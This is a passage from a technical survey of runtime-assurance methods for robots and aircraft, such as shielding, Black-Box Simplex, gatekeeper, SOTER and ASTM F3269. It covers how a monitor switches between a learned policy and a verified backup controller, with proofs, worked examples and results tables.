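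The proof also assumes that the simulation predicts the next state exactly. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to robots subject to random disturbances. Its backup controller stores a target resting point and a planned path to it.

A good terminal set is still necessary even with a better simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies shielding to robots with dynamics learned from data, and reports that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup and the size of the verified set around the resting point. Verifying a large enough set remains an open problem for complex robots that make and break contact with the ground.

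### Black-Box Simplex: keeping the last good plan

Some of the best candidates for a backup are hard to simulate reliably. For example, an optimiser that plans a path in each period may find a good plan in one period and none in the next. The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues therefore has the backup output its whole plan as a list of commands, which the monitor checks and stores.

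A list is permanently safe if the robot stays in the safe set while it carries out every command in turn and then repeats the last one forever. In each period:

1. The learned policy proposes a command for the current state.
2. The backup writes a list that begins with the policy's command and continues with its own commands for a retreat.
3. The monitor checks whether the new list is permanently safe. If it is, the new list replaces the stored one. If not, the stored list stays.
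4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored list to the motors and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, the monitor keeps it for the next period.

Suppose the rover is driving at 0.5 m/s and the policy proposes full acceleration for the next 0.1 s. The backup's list could contain one command of +1.6 m/s², four of −1.6, one of −0.2 and a final zero. If the monitor accepts the list, the rover accelerates. If the backup then produces a faulty list in the next period, or the check doesn't finish, the monitor sends the next stored command, −1.6 m/s², and the rover begins to brake. The policy regains control as soon as the monitor accepts a new list.

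Neither controller needs verification, because the monitor checks the effects of each list regardless of how a controller produced it. The robot only has to start with a permanently safe list, and the monitor must accept no other kind. A faulty backup can therefore only fail to supply new lists, in which case the robot carries out the last safe one. Mehmood and colleagues also give conditions under which the monitor never interferes: every command from the policy must leave the robot a safe retreat, the backup must always find a safe list if one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe list. Optimisers and neural networks will sometimes miss a safe list, so a real system will intervene more often than necessary.

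#### Robots crossing a circle

In the first case study, seven simulated robots start at rest on a circle of radius 10, and each must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. The policy steers the robots to their targets, and the backup steers them out of the circle. Both controllers are optimisers that plan ten steps of 0.3 seconds ahead. Neither guarantees a collision-free plan, and Mehmood and colleagues made both worse by limiting the optimisers' iterations. The monitor accepts a list of commands only if the robots keep the required distance throughout and their straight-line paths after the last command do not cross.

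At step 11, the backup proposed a list that would have left two robots on crossing paths. The monitor rejected it, and all seven robots got out safely by following the stored list. In a harder test with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten lists. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units to each other.

The stored commands are not corrected as the robots carry them out, so small errors add up. Mehmood and colleagues therefore replaced the single simulated path with one reachable set for all seven robots, which have 28 state variables in total. They represented the set as a zonotope, a shape that a computer can propagate through linear dynamics very quickly. The check took about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with a disturbance at every step, well within the 300-millisecond period. But these robots have linear dynamics, and the computation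 is much harder for nonlinear ones.

#### Collision avoidance between aircraft

The second case study uses a detailed nonlinear model of the F-16 with 16 state variables per aircraft. The aircraft start on a circle, and the policy flies each one straight across, which would make them collide in the middle. The backup consists of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks give turn advice for a pair of aircraft. Each aircraft runs them against every other aircraft and follows the advice for the closest one, although they weren't designed for this use. The monitor checks a new plan every two seconds and requires at least 1,500 feet between aircraft. By the end of the plan, every aircraft must be flying nearly level and the distance between every pair must have been growing for several seconds, so that the aircraft will keep moving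 apart if they then fly straight.

| Number of aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone (feet) | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, the networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were both safe, but the networks sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex changed their straight paths only slightly. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

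These results come from a simulation in which the monitor's model was exact and one monitor planned for all the aircraft. Computing time would also be a problem in flight. On the laptop, the model ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Simulating fifteen aircraft one after another would be only about 3.7 times faster than real time, so the monitor could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in a two-second period. A real system would have to simulate the aircraft in parallel.

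### gatekeeper: searching for the latest safe switch

Shielding and Black-Box Simplex both test a retreat that begins one period from now. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, search for the longest time for which the robot can carry on before it has to retreat. They wrote the method for a path planner, but it also works for a policy that the monitor can simulate. Whenever new sensor data arrive:

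1. The monitor simulates the robot following the plan for the longest time considered, T_H, and then the backup for T_B.
2. If this candidate is valid, the monitor commits to it, and the robot follows it until a later search replaces it.
3. If not, the monitor shortens T_S by T_H/N and tries again, down to T_S = T_H/N.
4. If no candidate is valid, the robot keeps following the trajectory to which the monitor last committed.

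Agrawal and colleagues tested gatekeeper in a simulation of a helicopter that follows the edge of a wildfire for 50 minutes. The helicopter should fly at 15 m/s about 100 m from the fire. Its only information about the fire is a thermal image every ten seconds and an upper limit of 8 km/h on how fast the fire can spread. The backup controller flies the helicopter directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread. This retreat doesn't end at a fixed position, so the terminal set moves outwards with time.

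| Method | Closest approach to the fire (m) | Average distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Median computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32 inside the fire | 98 | 15.1 | 27 |
| FASTER, a planner that avoids the fire over a limited horizon | 40 | 101 | 12.6 | 79 |
| Blending the plan with the backup | 81 | 240 | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| gatekeeper | 49 | 108 | 14.9 | 3.4 |

FASTER kept the helicopter out of the fire but flew it into a pocket that the fire then closed. gatekeeper avoided the pocket because it could not find a safe way to leave it later. Blending was also safe, but the backup flies at right angles to the planned course, so any blending pushed the helicopter off course. In a later version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor among obstacles that it sensed in flight.

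The guarantee assumes that new sensor data never turn a state once classified as safe into an unsafe one. In the wildfire example, this holds as long as the fire never spreads faster than the assumed limit. Agrawal and colleagues also had to allow for wind, which can push the helicopter off its path. A margin just wide enough for this drift is too small, because the helicopter may be at the edge of the margin when the next search begins. A new candidate from there needs the same margin again, so it reaches into the fire and fails the check. Every later search may fail in the same way, leaving the helicopter under backup control for good. Checking each candidate with a margin wider than the drift prevents this.

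Because gatekeeper checks further ahead, it must store its plan. Shielding only lets the robot enter states from which the backup works immediately, so the monitor can discard each simulation after the period. gatekeeper also accepts states from which an immediate retreat would fail but a later one would succeed. If the next search finds nothing in such a state, the committed trajectory may be the only one the monitor has verified as safe.

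A coarse search alone can cause this. The helicopter's planner looks 120 seconds ahead, and the search tries ten switching times, 12 seconds apart. If the committed trajectory had 60 seconds left before the retreat, it has 50 left at the next image, and the search tries 48 and 60 but not 50. Kim and colleagues' version switches to the backup if a search finds no valid candidate. Their search tries every whole decision period, so with an exact model it always finds the remainder of the old trajectory. With a coarser search, the same rule could start a retreat that the monitor has never checked.

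*R3R* (2025) applies the method to several robots. Each robot broadcasts its committed trajectory, and the others check their own candidates against it, so they need no central monitor. *SEAMLiS* (2026) applies the method to exploring robots with a limited field of view. The unverified controller turns a robot's sensor to see as much new territory as possible, and the backup turns it back to the direction of travel before the robot can drive into an area it has not seen. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives bounds on how far gatekeeper's trajectories fall short of the best possible ones, and on how the choice of backup affects this.

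### Why testing only an immediate retreat is conservative

Kim and colleagues prove that shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. Let Δ be the decision period, with Δ ≤ T_H. If shielding accepts the policy's command in state s, the candidate with T_S = Δ is valid. gatekeeper looks for the longest valid T_S between 0 and T_H, so it finds a value of at least Δ and also accepts the policy in s. If Δ is the only switching time that gatekeeper may try, the two methods make the same decisions.

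The reverse does not hold, because an escape route can close for a while and open again. Suppose a car is driving in a clear lane, and its backup is a change to an empty lane two lanes over. Another vehicle in the lane between them will block any lane change that begins between 1 and 4 seconds from now. With a decision period of 0.05 s, shielding accepts the policy until 0.95 s, when it tests a lane change that would begin at 1.00 s. That test fails, so the car changes lanes at once, although it could have stayed in its lane safely. gatekeeper also tests a lane change that begins after 5 seconds. That one is valid, so the car drives on.

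But for those three seconds the car has no escape route, and it is safe only if the policy and the other vehicle both behave as the monitor predicted. Shielding avoids this risk. It relies on the policy for only one command, which the monitor already has, whereas gatekeeper must predict what the policy will do for several seconds. That may be impossible for a policy that acts on camera images.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods, including backup barrier functions, in two simulated tasks. Backup barrier functions use an optimising filter to keep the robot in states from which an immediate backup would succeed. The unverified controllers were conventional, so they were easy to simulate.

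In the first task, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s must reach a goal along a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 m/s. The backup drives the robot to the only shelter, a pocket in the side wall. gatekeeper could try switching times of up to 10 seconds (T_H), followed by 12 seconds of backup (T_B). The second task uses a five-lane highway and a car model with eight state variables, including tyre forces. The car follows its lane at 10 m/s, and the backup changes to another lane. Here T_H was 6 seconds and T_B was 3 seconds.

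| | Backup barrier functions | Shielding | gatekeeper | gatekeeper, parallel search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: unverified controller kept (% of steps) | 28.8 | 55.3 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Hallway: reached the goal | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hallway: average computing time (ms) | 10.33 | 1.31 | 10.86 | 1.30 |
| Highway: unverified controller kept (% of steps) | 60.8 | 67.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Highway: reached the goal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
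| Highway: average computing time (ms) | 27.90 | 2.64 | 3.63 | 2.97 |

In the hallway, the robot under shielding returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket for the obstacle to pass once, then drove to the goal. The goal is also in the terminal set, so a trajectory that ends there is valid even if it passes through points from which the robot could no longer return to the pocket. The switching times gatekeeper found averaged 6 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for shielding.

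The search can run each candidate on its own processor core, and this parallel version took about as long as shielding in both tasks. The sequential version was also fast in the highway task, because it tried the longest candidate first and that candidate was always valid.

These figures are averages over only five trials per task, with random starting positions. On the highway, the other vehicles were in the same arrangement every time. Dimitra Panagou, one of gatekeeper's inventors, co-wrote the comparison. Both tasks also contain the kind of temporarily closed escape route that gatekeeper handles best. The theorem does not depend on the choice of tasks, but it compares decisions only in a single state, so it does not guarantee that gatekeeper will do better over a whole task.

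The hallway also shows how far ahead gatekeeper may have to predict. A full candidate lasts 22 seconds, in which the obstacle travels 66 m. The obstacle is easy to forecast because it moves regularly, but a person in the same hallway would not be. Shielding also needs long forecasts because it simulates 12 seconds of backup, but it uses them only to confirm a retreat. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding when T_H is short or the search is coarse.

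### Reachable sets in real time

When simulating a single path is not enough, the monitor can compute a reachable set, but for a long time this was too slow to do while the robot was moving. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), the journal version of a 2014 paper by Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha, combines a safe region computed in advance with a reachability computation that runs while the machine operates. For an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, the combined method verified a region more than twice as large as the earlier approach did. The program also ran on small embedded processors, including simple microcontrollers.

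The algorithm covers the robot's possible states with boxes, one for each short time step. It begins with large steps, which give a quick result but make the boxes too big. If time is left, it halves the step and starts again, which doubles the number of boxes and makes them tighter. In every round, the boxes contain all the states the robot could reach. Stopping early can therefore cause a false alarm, but it never makes the check miss a danger that the model includes.

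Musau, Hamilton, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, ran this algorithm on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car chooses a new command every 50 milliseconds, and the monitor may use 25 milliseconds of each period. The monitor computes where the car could go if it held the proposed command for one second, roughly the time it needs to stop from 1.5 m/s. It assumes that opponents keep their present speed and direction. If the boxes computed for the car touch a wall, a traffic cone or an opponent's boxes, the backup takes over until the policy's commands have passed the check for 30 periods in a row.

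The monitor checks that the proposed command causes no collision within a second. Unlike the validity test described above, this check does not simulate the backup, so it does not show that the backup could still avoid a collision afterwards. The backup, which is unverified, steers towards the largest gap at up to 0.3 m/s and stops if anything comes within half a metre.

Musau and colleagues tried three policies in simulation: a controller that follows the middle of the track, a controller that steers towards the largest gap, and a neural network that steers from camera images and learned by imitating the first controller. Each drove five one-minute runs in each of 12 settings, which differed in speed, number of cars and whether there were cones on the track. Adding up their percentages gives the following totals.

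| Policy | Runs with a collision, no monitor (of 60) | Runs with a collision, monitor and backup (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the middle of the track | 34 | 0 |
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 | 10 |
| Neural network with camera | 41 | 12 |

The monitor and backup eliminated the track follower's collisions and most of the neural network's, but made the gap-seeking policy less safe. With the monitor, that policy had ten collisions, all at the lowest speed, 0.5 m/s, in the races with fewer cars, where it had none on its own. The share of its commands that passed the check in those races fell from about 88% to 17%. Musau and colleagues do not explain this. The backup drives more slowly than the opponents, which move at 0.5 m/s, so they may have hit the car from behind.

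The monitor also intervened often when there was little danger. Driving on its own at 1.0 m/s, the gap-seeking policy had one collision in 20 runs, but about a third of its commands failed the check because it tends to drive close to walls and other cars. The check also assumes that the car holds one command for a full second, which adds to the false alarms, since a car entering a bend would not really steer in the same direction for that long. Musau and colleagues would prefer to simulate the policy itself, but for the camera network they would have to generate the images the car is going to see. In later experiments, computing more than one second ahead removed the remaining collisions, but the backup then drove much more of the time.

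On the car's own computer, the check usually took about 10 milliseconds, and it exceeded the 25-millisecond budget in at most 0.03% of periods on average. The computer ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that a program finishes on time, so the monitor still needs a rule for the periods when it misses its deadline. In those periods, Black-Box Simplex uses the stored list.

Uncertainty in the model affected how often the neural network drove much more than computing time did. With an exact model and an exactly known position, the network drove about 80% of the time. When Musau and colleagues let the car model's parameters vary by up to 30%, the boxes covered about eight times the area and the network drove 45% of the time. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the network drove less than 2% of the time with a parameter variation of 45%.

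## Proving that the switched robot stays safe

The rover's safety argument assumed that the monitor receives each command before the motors do and can replace it at once. In many robots, the learned policy, the backup and the monitor are separate processes that run at different rates, and the policy may send several commands between two of the monitor's decisions. A proof for such a robot has to allow for these delays. It also has to cover every switch to the backup and back, because there may be many on one trip. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof that does both.

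SOTER is a programming framework for robots. Each process wakes at a fixed interval, reads the latest messages and publishes a result, such as a motor command. The programmer declares a module with a policy, a backup, a decision period and two test functions, and the compiler generates the monitor. In one drone module, the policy runs every 10 milliseconds, the backup every 60 and the monitor every 150.

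### The switching rule and its conditions

Let Δ be the decision period, and let Reach(s, t) be the set of all states that the robot could pass through within time t from state s, under any commands the policy could possibly send. The module has a region R, which the robot must never leave, and a smaller region Q inside it. At each decision, the monitor does the following:

- If the policy is driving and Reach(s, 2Δ) is not entirely inside R, the backup takes over.
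- If the backup is driving and s is in Q, the policy takes over.
- In all other cases, the same controller continues.

Desai and colleagues impose four conditions on a module:

- **Timing:** the monitor runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often.
- **Backup safety:** if the robot is in R and the backup drives, the robot stays in R forever.
- **Backup liveness:** from every state in R, the backup brings the robot into Q within a finite time and then keeps it there for at least Δ, so that the monitor notices.
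- **Safer region:** from every state in Q, the robot stays in R for at least 2Δ, whatever commands the policy sends.

Desai and colleagues call R the "safe" region. But backup safety requires that the backup can keep the robot inside R, so R corresponds to the recoverable set rather than the ordinary safe set.

### The proof

The proof shows that one of two statements is true at every moment. Either the backup is driving and the robot is in R, or the policy is driving and Reach(s, Δ) lies inside R. In the second situation, even the worst possible commands could not take the robot out of R within one period. At each decision there are four possibilities:

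- The backup keeps control. Backup safety then keeps the robot in R.
- The backup hands control to the policy. The robot is in Q, so it cannot leave R for 2Δ. Throughout the next period at least Δ of that time remains, so the second statement stays true until the next decision.
- The policy keeps control. The monitor has just found that Reach(s, 2Δ) lies inside R, so the robot again has 2Δ in hand, and the same reasoning applies.
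- The backup takes control from the policy. Just before the decision, Reach(s, Δ) was inside R, so the robot cannot leave R within the next period. The backup runs at least once in that time, and from then on backup safety applies.

SOTER starts every module with the backup in control. If the robot starts in R, no sequence of switches can therefore take it out.

### Why the monitor looks two periods ahead

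The monitor needs one period of look-ahead because it will not check again until the next decision. It needs a second because the backup controller may not run until almost a full period after the monitor selects it, and until then the motors carry out the policy's last command.

Suppose the rover's monitor looked only one period ahead. The rover is 0.41 m from a wall and moving at 0.5 m/s. It passes the test, which requires 0.404 m, and the policy accelerates at full power. One period later the rover is 0.352 m from the wall and moving at 0.66 m/s. Its state is still recoverable, and the monitor selects the backup. If the backup's process then takes another 0.1 s to run, the rover reaches its top speed of 0.8 m/s and is 0.278 m from the wall. It needs 0.2 m to stop, so it comes to rest 0.078 m from the wall instead of 0.2 m.

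With the two-period rule, the monitor assumes full acceleration for 0.2 s. From 0.5 m/s, the rover covers 0.132 m in that time and reaches its top speed. It then needs 0.2 m to brake and 0.21 m of clearance, so the takeover distance is 0.542 m.

| Speed (m/s) | Smallest recoverable distance (m) | Takeover distance, one period (m) | Takeover distance, two periods (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.274 |
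| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.404 | 0.542 |
| 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.490 | 0.570 |

The extra distance reduces the policy's top speed in narrow places. In the earlier example of a passage with 0.3 m of room on each side, the two-period rule lowers it from 0.54 m/s, the limit for recoverable states, to about 0.06 m/s.

Running all three processes twice as often halves the look-ahead and brings the takeover distance at 0.5 m/s back to 0.404 m. Running the backup more often than the monitor also allows a shorter look-ahead, because the proof only requires Δ plus the longest wait for the backup's first command. In the drone module above, that is 150 + 60 = 210 milliseconds instead of 300. If the monitor can send the backup's command itself, the wait is zero and a look-ahead of one period is enough, as in the one-step takeover tests. SOTER's fixed 2Δ is simpler and covers the slowest backup that the timing condition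 allows.

### What the theorem does and does not guarantee

The theorem's only assumption about the policy is that its commands stay within known limits. It does not rely on backup liveness, so a robot whose backup lacks liveness stays safe but may remain under the backup's control permanently.

Desai and colleagues also present the safer-region condition as a protection against oscillation, but it lasts only one decision period. The condition keeps the robot in R for 2Δ after the monitor returns control to the policy. At the next decision, only Δ of that time remains, but the monitor again checks 2Δ ahead. Suppose the rover's monitor returns control when the rover is 0.55 m from a wall and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s. If the policy holds that speed, the rover is 0.50 m away one period later, and the backup takes over again.

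In their drone tests, Desai and colleagues define Q as the set of states in R from which the robot cannot leave R within 2Δ. This return condition is the exact opposite of the takeover condition, so there is no gap between them. They acknowledge that a large Q and a short period make repeated switching more likely, and they leave both choices to the programmer. Phan and colleagues consider the return rule too conservative because it accounts for every possible command, including ones the policy would never choose.

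### Several modules in one robot

Desai and colleagues put three of the unverified parts of a drone's software into separate modules: a planner that computes waypoints, a controller that flies between them, and a battery module that decides when to abandon the mission and land. They prove that if each module meets the conditions on its own, and no two modules share a process or publish the same output, the combined system keeps all of their guarantees. This holds because each module's conditions already allow for any behaviour outside that module, and adding another module only restricts what can happen there.

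The battery module subtracts the most charge the drone could use in 2Δ from its present charge. If the result is less than the charge it needs to land from its maximum height, the backup lands the drone. For example, if landing takes 15% of the battery and two periods use at most 1%, the backup takes over below 16%. The policy regains control only when the charge is above 85%, so this module can hardly oscillate. Desai and colleagues define R here as any charge above zero, but that definition violates backup safety, because a drone flying high with 1% left cannot land. The takeover test reserves enough charge for landing, so in effect the module keeps the drone in the smaller, recoverable set.

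The composition theorem is not enough when one module's backup depends on another module's behaviour. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a rover that visits a series of targets without a map and must never run out of power. When the charge is low, the planner's backup sends the rover back to the last charging station it passed. This works only if the navigation module retraces the outward path within a known energy budget, and only navigation's backup guarantees that. If only the planner switched to its backup, the rover could take a longer way back and run out of power.

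Phan and colleagues therefore connect the two monitors, so that a takeover in the planner forces one in navigation. Each component has a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others, and the proof checks that every assumption matches another component's guarantee. Using navigation's guarantee, they derive a takeover condition for the planner:

charge ≤ 2E + T + (1 + ε)F

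Here E is the most energy the rover can use in one planning period. It counts twice because the rover may use that much driving out and the same again driving back. T is the energy needed to turn round, F is the energy spent since the last station, and ε allows for errors in retracing the path. In a simulated run with a full charge of 100 units, the backup took over at 29.07 units and the rover reached the station with 0.07 left. That run assumed no errors and set ε to zero, so a real rover would need a larger reserve.

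A single central monitor could also coordinate the components, but it would need a separate recoverable set for every combination of controllers. Ten modules with two controllers each have 1,024 combinations.

### What happened when drones used it

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a real 3DR Iris quadrotor and in simulation. They assumed that all obstacles were fixed and known in advance and that there was no wind. On a course through four points, the drone averaged 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, but it sometimes hit obstacles. It averaged 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 with the monitor choosing between them. In a separate test, they planted bugs in the planner so that some of its routes ran through obstacles, and protected the planner with a module that checks the waypoints.

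The largest test was a simulation in which a drone flew about 1,505 km between random points over 104 hours. The unverified controllers flew it more than 96% of the time. Desai and colleagues count 109 cases in which a backup took over and avoided a potential failure, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had correctly selected the backup, but the computer did not run the backup's process in time.

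The crashes do not contradict the theorem, because its timing condition failed. But the drone crashed about once every three hours, and if the 109 cases include only successful takeovers, as the description suggests, almost one takeover in four came too late. The test software used ordinary operating-system timers. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they left that test for future work.

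### Proofs that a computer checks

Desai and colleagues proved their theorem on paper. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues present a proof they developed at NASA's Langley Research Center with the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover in which a person directs the proof and the computer checks every step. They describe the robot as a hybrid program, a formula that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. The program chooses between the policy and the backup any number of times. If a condition M holds, the policy controls the robot, with at most τ seconds between two checks of M. Otherwise, the backup controls it for any length of time. M is the opposite of the takeover condition.

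Let S be the safety requirement and G a property that is strong enough for the backup to work with, which corresponds to being in the recoverable set. To prove that the robot always satisfies S, a designer has to prove three statements:

1. At the start, S holds, and at least one of M and G holds.
2. If the policy starts in a safe state and drives under the monitor, S holds when it stops, and so does at least one of M and G.
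3. If the backup starts in a state with property G, S holds for as long as it drives.

The PVS theorem prover has already checked that these three statements imply safety, so a designer only has to prove the statements for a particular robot. The designer needs to know the policy's limits, but not how it works internally.

Slagel and colleagues apply this to a vehicle that starts at rest, at a distance L from a point it must not pass. The policy may accelerate at up to A, and the backup brakes at A. If the monitor could check continuously, the policy could accelerate over the first half of the distance and leave the second half for braking. With up to τ seconds between checks, the monitor must take over earlier, at the position

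(√(AL) − Aτ)² / (2A).

If L is 8 m and A is 2 m/s², the halfway point is at 4 m. With a check every 0.1 s, the takeover position is 3.61 m, and with a check every 0.5 s it is 2.25 m. With a check every 2 s it is zero, so the vehicle could not safely drive beyond its starting point before a check. In general, the check interval τ cannot exceed √(L/A). Slagel and colleagues report that working through the proof was crucial in discovering this limit.

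The formula in their paper leaves out A in two places and is correct only if A equals 1. With the numbers above and a check every 0.1 s, the formula would let the policy drive to 7.6 m, although the vehicle may need 4 m to brake from the speed limit in M. PVS checks only the statements entered into it, so engineers still have to make sure that the robot's code and any formula they copy from a paper match what PVS has proved.

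The hybrid program also models the backup as acting as soon as a check fails, so it allows for one interval between checks, while SOTER allows for two. A designer whose backup starts late would have to add the delay to τ.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier framework to cover returning control to the learned policy. It gives the backup its own monitored condition N. The backup has control while N holds, and the designer must prove that M holds whenever N does not. A further rule shows only that the robot regains M in at least one possible run after a takeover. SOTER's liveness condition is stronger because it requires every run under the backup to reach Q.

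In one of the paper's examples, a drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by moving sideways until the two are a distance D apart. If it accelerates sideways at A, this takes √(2D/A) seconds. The monitor must therefore take over while the aircraft are still more than D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)) apart along the line of flight, where V is the top speed of each aircraft and τ is the time between checks. With D = 50 m, A = 2 m/s², V = 15 m/s and τ = 0.5 s, that distance is about 277 m, including 15 m due to τ.

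### What every such proof assumes

A computer-checked proof depends on the same assumptions about the robot as a proof on paper. The rover example shows what can happen when one of those assumptions fails. The figures in the first three rows assume that the rover is moving at 0.5 m/s and that the backup takes over at 0.542 m, after the worst possible two periods.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Result |
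|---|---|---|
| The monitor knows the state to within a known error | The sensor overstates the distance by 0.05 m | The rover stops 0.05 m too close |
| The model is accurate | A wet floor halves the braking force | The rover stops 0.01 m from the obstacle |
| Commands stay within known limits | The motors deliver twice the assumed acceleration | The rover stops 0.014 m too close |
| Every process runs on time | The backup's process starts late | The rover keeps accelerating, as SOTER's simulated drones kept flying |
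| The monitor and the switch work | The policy's software overwrites the switch setting | The backup never takes over |

Designers can deal with some of these failures in advance by adding a known sensor error to the takeover distance and computing the reachable set for the weakest braking they expect. Clamping a controller's output forces its commands into the permitted range, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. In SOTER, the monitors turn the controllers' outputs on and off through shared memory, so the design must prevent faulty policy software from writing there. One way to do that is to use isolated virtual machines, as Nesti and colleagues do. Tests are still necessary, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reports one with deliberately injected faults.

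### What aviation practice requires of the monitor

Aircraft designers can follow *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, from the international standards organisation ASTM. It is mainly for drones with functions not developed to normal aviation standards, including neural networks. The standard prescribes an architecture and leaves the method of proof to the designer, but many of its requirements correspond to assumptions in the proofs above.

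The monitor must continuously evaluate the aircraft, the unverified function or the commands that reach the aircraft, and detect behaviour that would take the aircraft out of the safe state. It must then select a suitable backup in time, and always select exactly one source of commands. If there are several backups, it needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. If there are several monitors, an additional component must settle conflicts between them. Like SOTER, the standard allows several switching systems on one aircraft only if they do not control the same output.

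An input manager checks data before the monitor and the backup use them. For example, it can reject a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees, or compare readings from several sensors. ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. For SOTER's simulated drones, this would have included the time the backup's process spent waiting to run.

Designers must also determine the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect a problem and at least one backup can respond to it. If a drone's monitor can detect obstacles only in daylight and its backup can land only on open ground, the operator may use the system only in daylight and over open ground. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the revision of that standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues add that the monitor, switch and backup must meet the same assurance level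 as the function they protect. For a safety-critical flight function, that can be the highest level in aviation.

The ASTM standard requires that a switch between controllers cause no adverse transients, such as a sudden jolt, but it only recommends preventing frequent switching. It also recommends that designers set the takeover threshold so that the rate of false alarms is acceptable, and that they not use the architecture to make up for a badly designed controller. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so designers must deal with it separately.

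## Giving control back to the learned policy

A takeover keeps the robot safe, but the robot usually needs the learned policy to finish its task at a reasonable speed, or at all. The monitor therefore checks a return condition in every period while the backup is in control. Published designs use five kinds of return condition, which differ in the information they require about the policy and in how long they leave the backup in control.

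### Five kinds of return condition

Some monitors never return control automatically. In the early Simplex designs, for example, an engineer had to do it by hand. This approach requires no knowledge of the policy, but the backup controller keeps running the robot until someone intervenes.

If the monitor has only the limits on the policy's commands, it can return control when no permitted command could do harm within a set time, which is two decision periods in SOTER. For example, if the rover simulated by Phan and colleagues started from rest facing a wall, full acceleration for two periods would move it 0.032 m and bring it to 0.32 m/s, and braking would take another 0.032 m. The rover must also stay at least 0.21 m from the wall, so the policy can take over again once the rover is 0.274 m away. The time before control returns depends on how fast the backup moves the robot away from danger.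 In SOTER's battery module, it is the time needed to recharge the battery.

A monitor that can run the policy on a model of the robot can simulate the next T periods and return control if the takeover condition stays false throughout. A cautious policy then regains control in places where the worst-case rule would keep the backup controller in charge. But the monitor also has to predict all the policy's inputs, which is easy for the rover's distance readings and hard for camera images.

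A simpler rule is to return control once the robot is a set margin away from the states that trigger a takeover. Damare and colleagues wait until the barrier function is at least as large as the change it would undergo in m periods at its present rate, and until every state variable is m periods away from its limits. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* returns control once the Lyapunov function has fallen to a chosen fraction α of its value at the edge of a verified ellipse.

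The margin can also be a minimum time under backup control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) let the backup drive a delivery robot for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest the backup took to return to the path in their simulations. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in that time. Their square test track had straights of 7.5 and 10 m, so a takeover at one corner could use up most of the next straight. The robot averaged 0.49 m/s on this track, no faster than the backup alone, while the policy alone averaged 0.73 m/s. Jäger and colleagues attribute the low speed partly to the long wait and partly to their conservative estimate of the recoverable set.

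Finally, the monitor can ignore the history and check each new command on its own, as in model predictive shielding and Black-Box Simplex. A command that passes goes to the motors even if the one before it failed, so the backup may drive for as little as one period. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* works the same way. When Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex with seven robots, they did not let control return after a switch, to show that the stored commands alone keep the robots safe. They allowed it to return in the test with twelve robots.

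The following distances are for the rover at rest, facing a wall.

| Return condition | What the monitor needs from the policy | Distance at which the policy regains control (m) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | nothing | a person decides |
| No command could do harm for two periods | limits on its commands | 0.274 |
| A simulation over T = 10 triggers no takeover | the policy and its future inputs | 0.21 if it drives straight away from the wall, about 1.1 if it drives at the wall with full power |
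| Margin of five periods at top speed | its top speed | 0.81 |
| The next command passes a fresh check | the next command | 0.21 if it drives straight away, 0.226 if it drives at the wall with full power |

The test's time horizon matters as much as the information available to the monitor. For example, simulating a reckless policy for one second is a stricter test than assuming worst-case behavior for 0.2 seconds.

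### The Neural Simplex Architecture

The margin of five periods comes from the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues. It consists of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a verified backup, a monitor, and a module that retrains the network while the backup drives. In each period, the monitor applies these rules:

- If the network was driving and its new command meets the takeover condition, the backup takes over.
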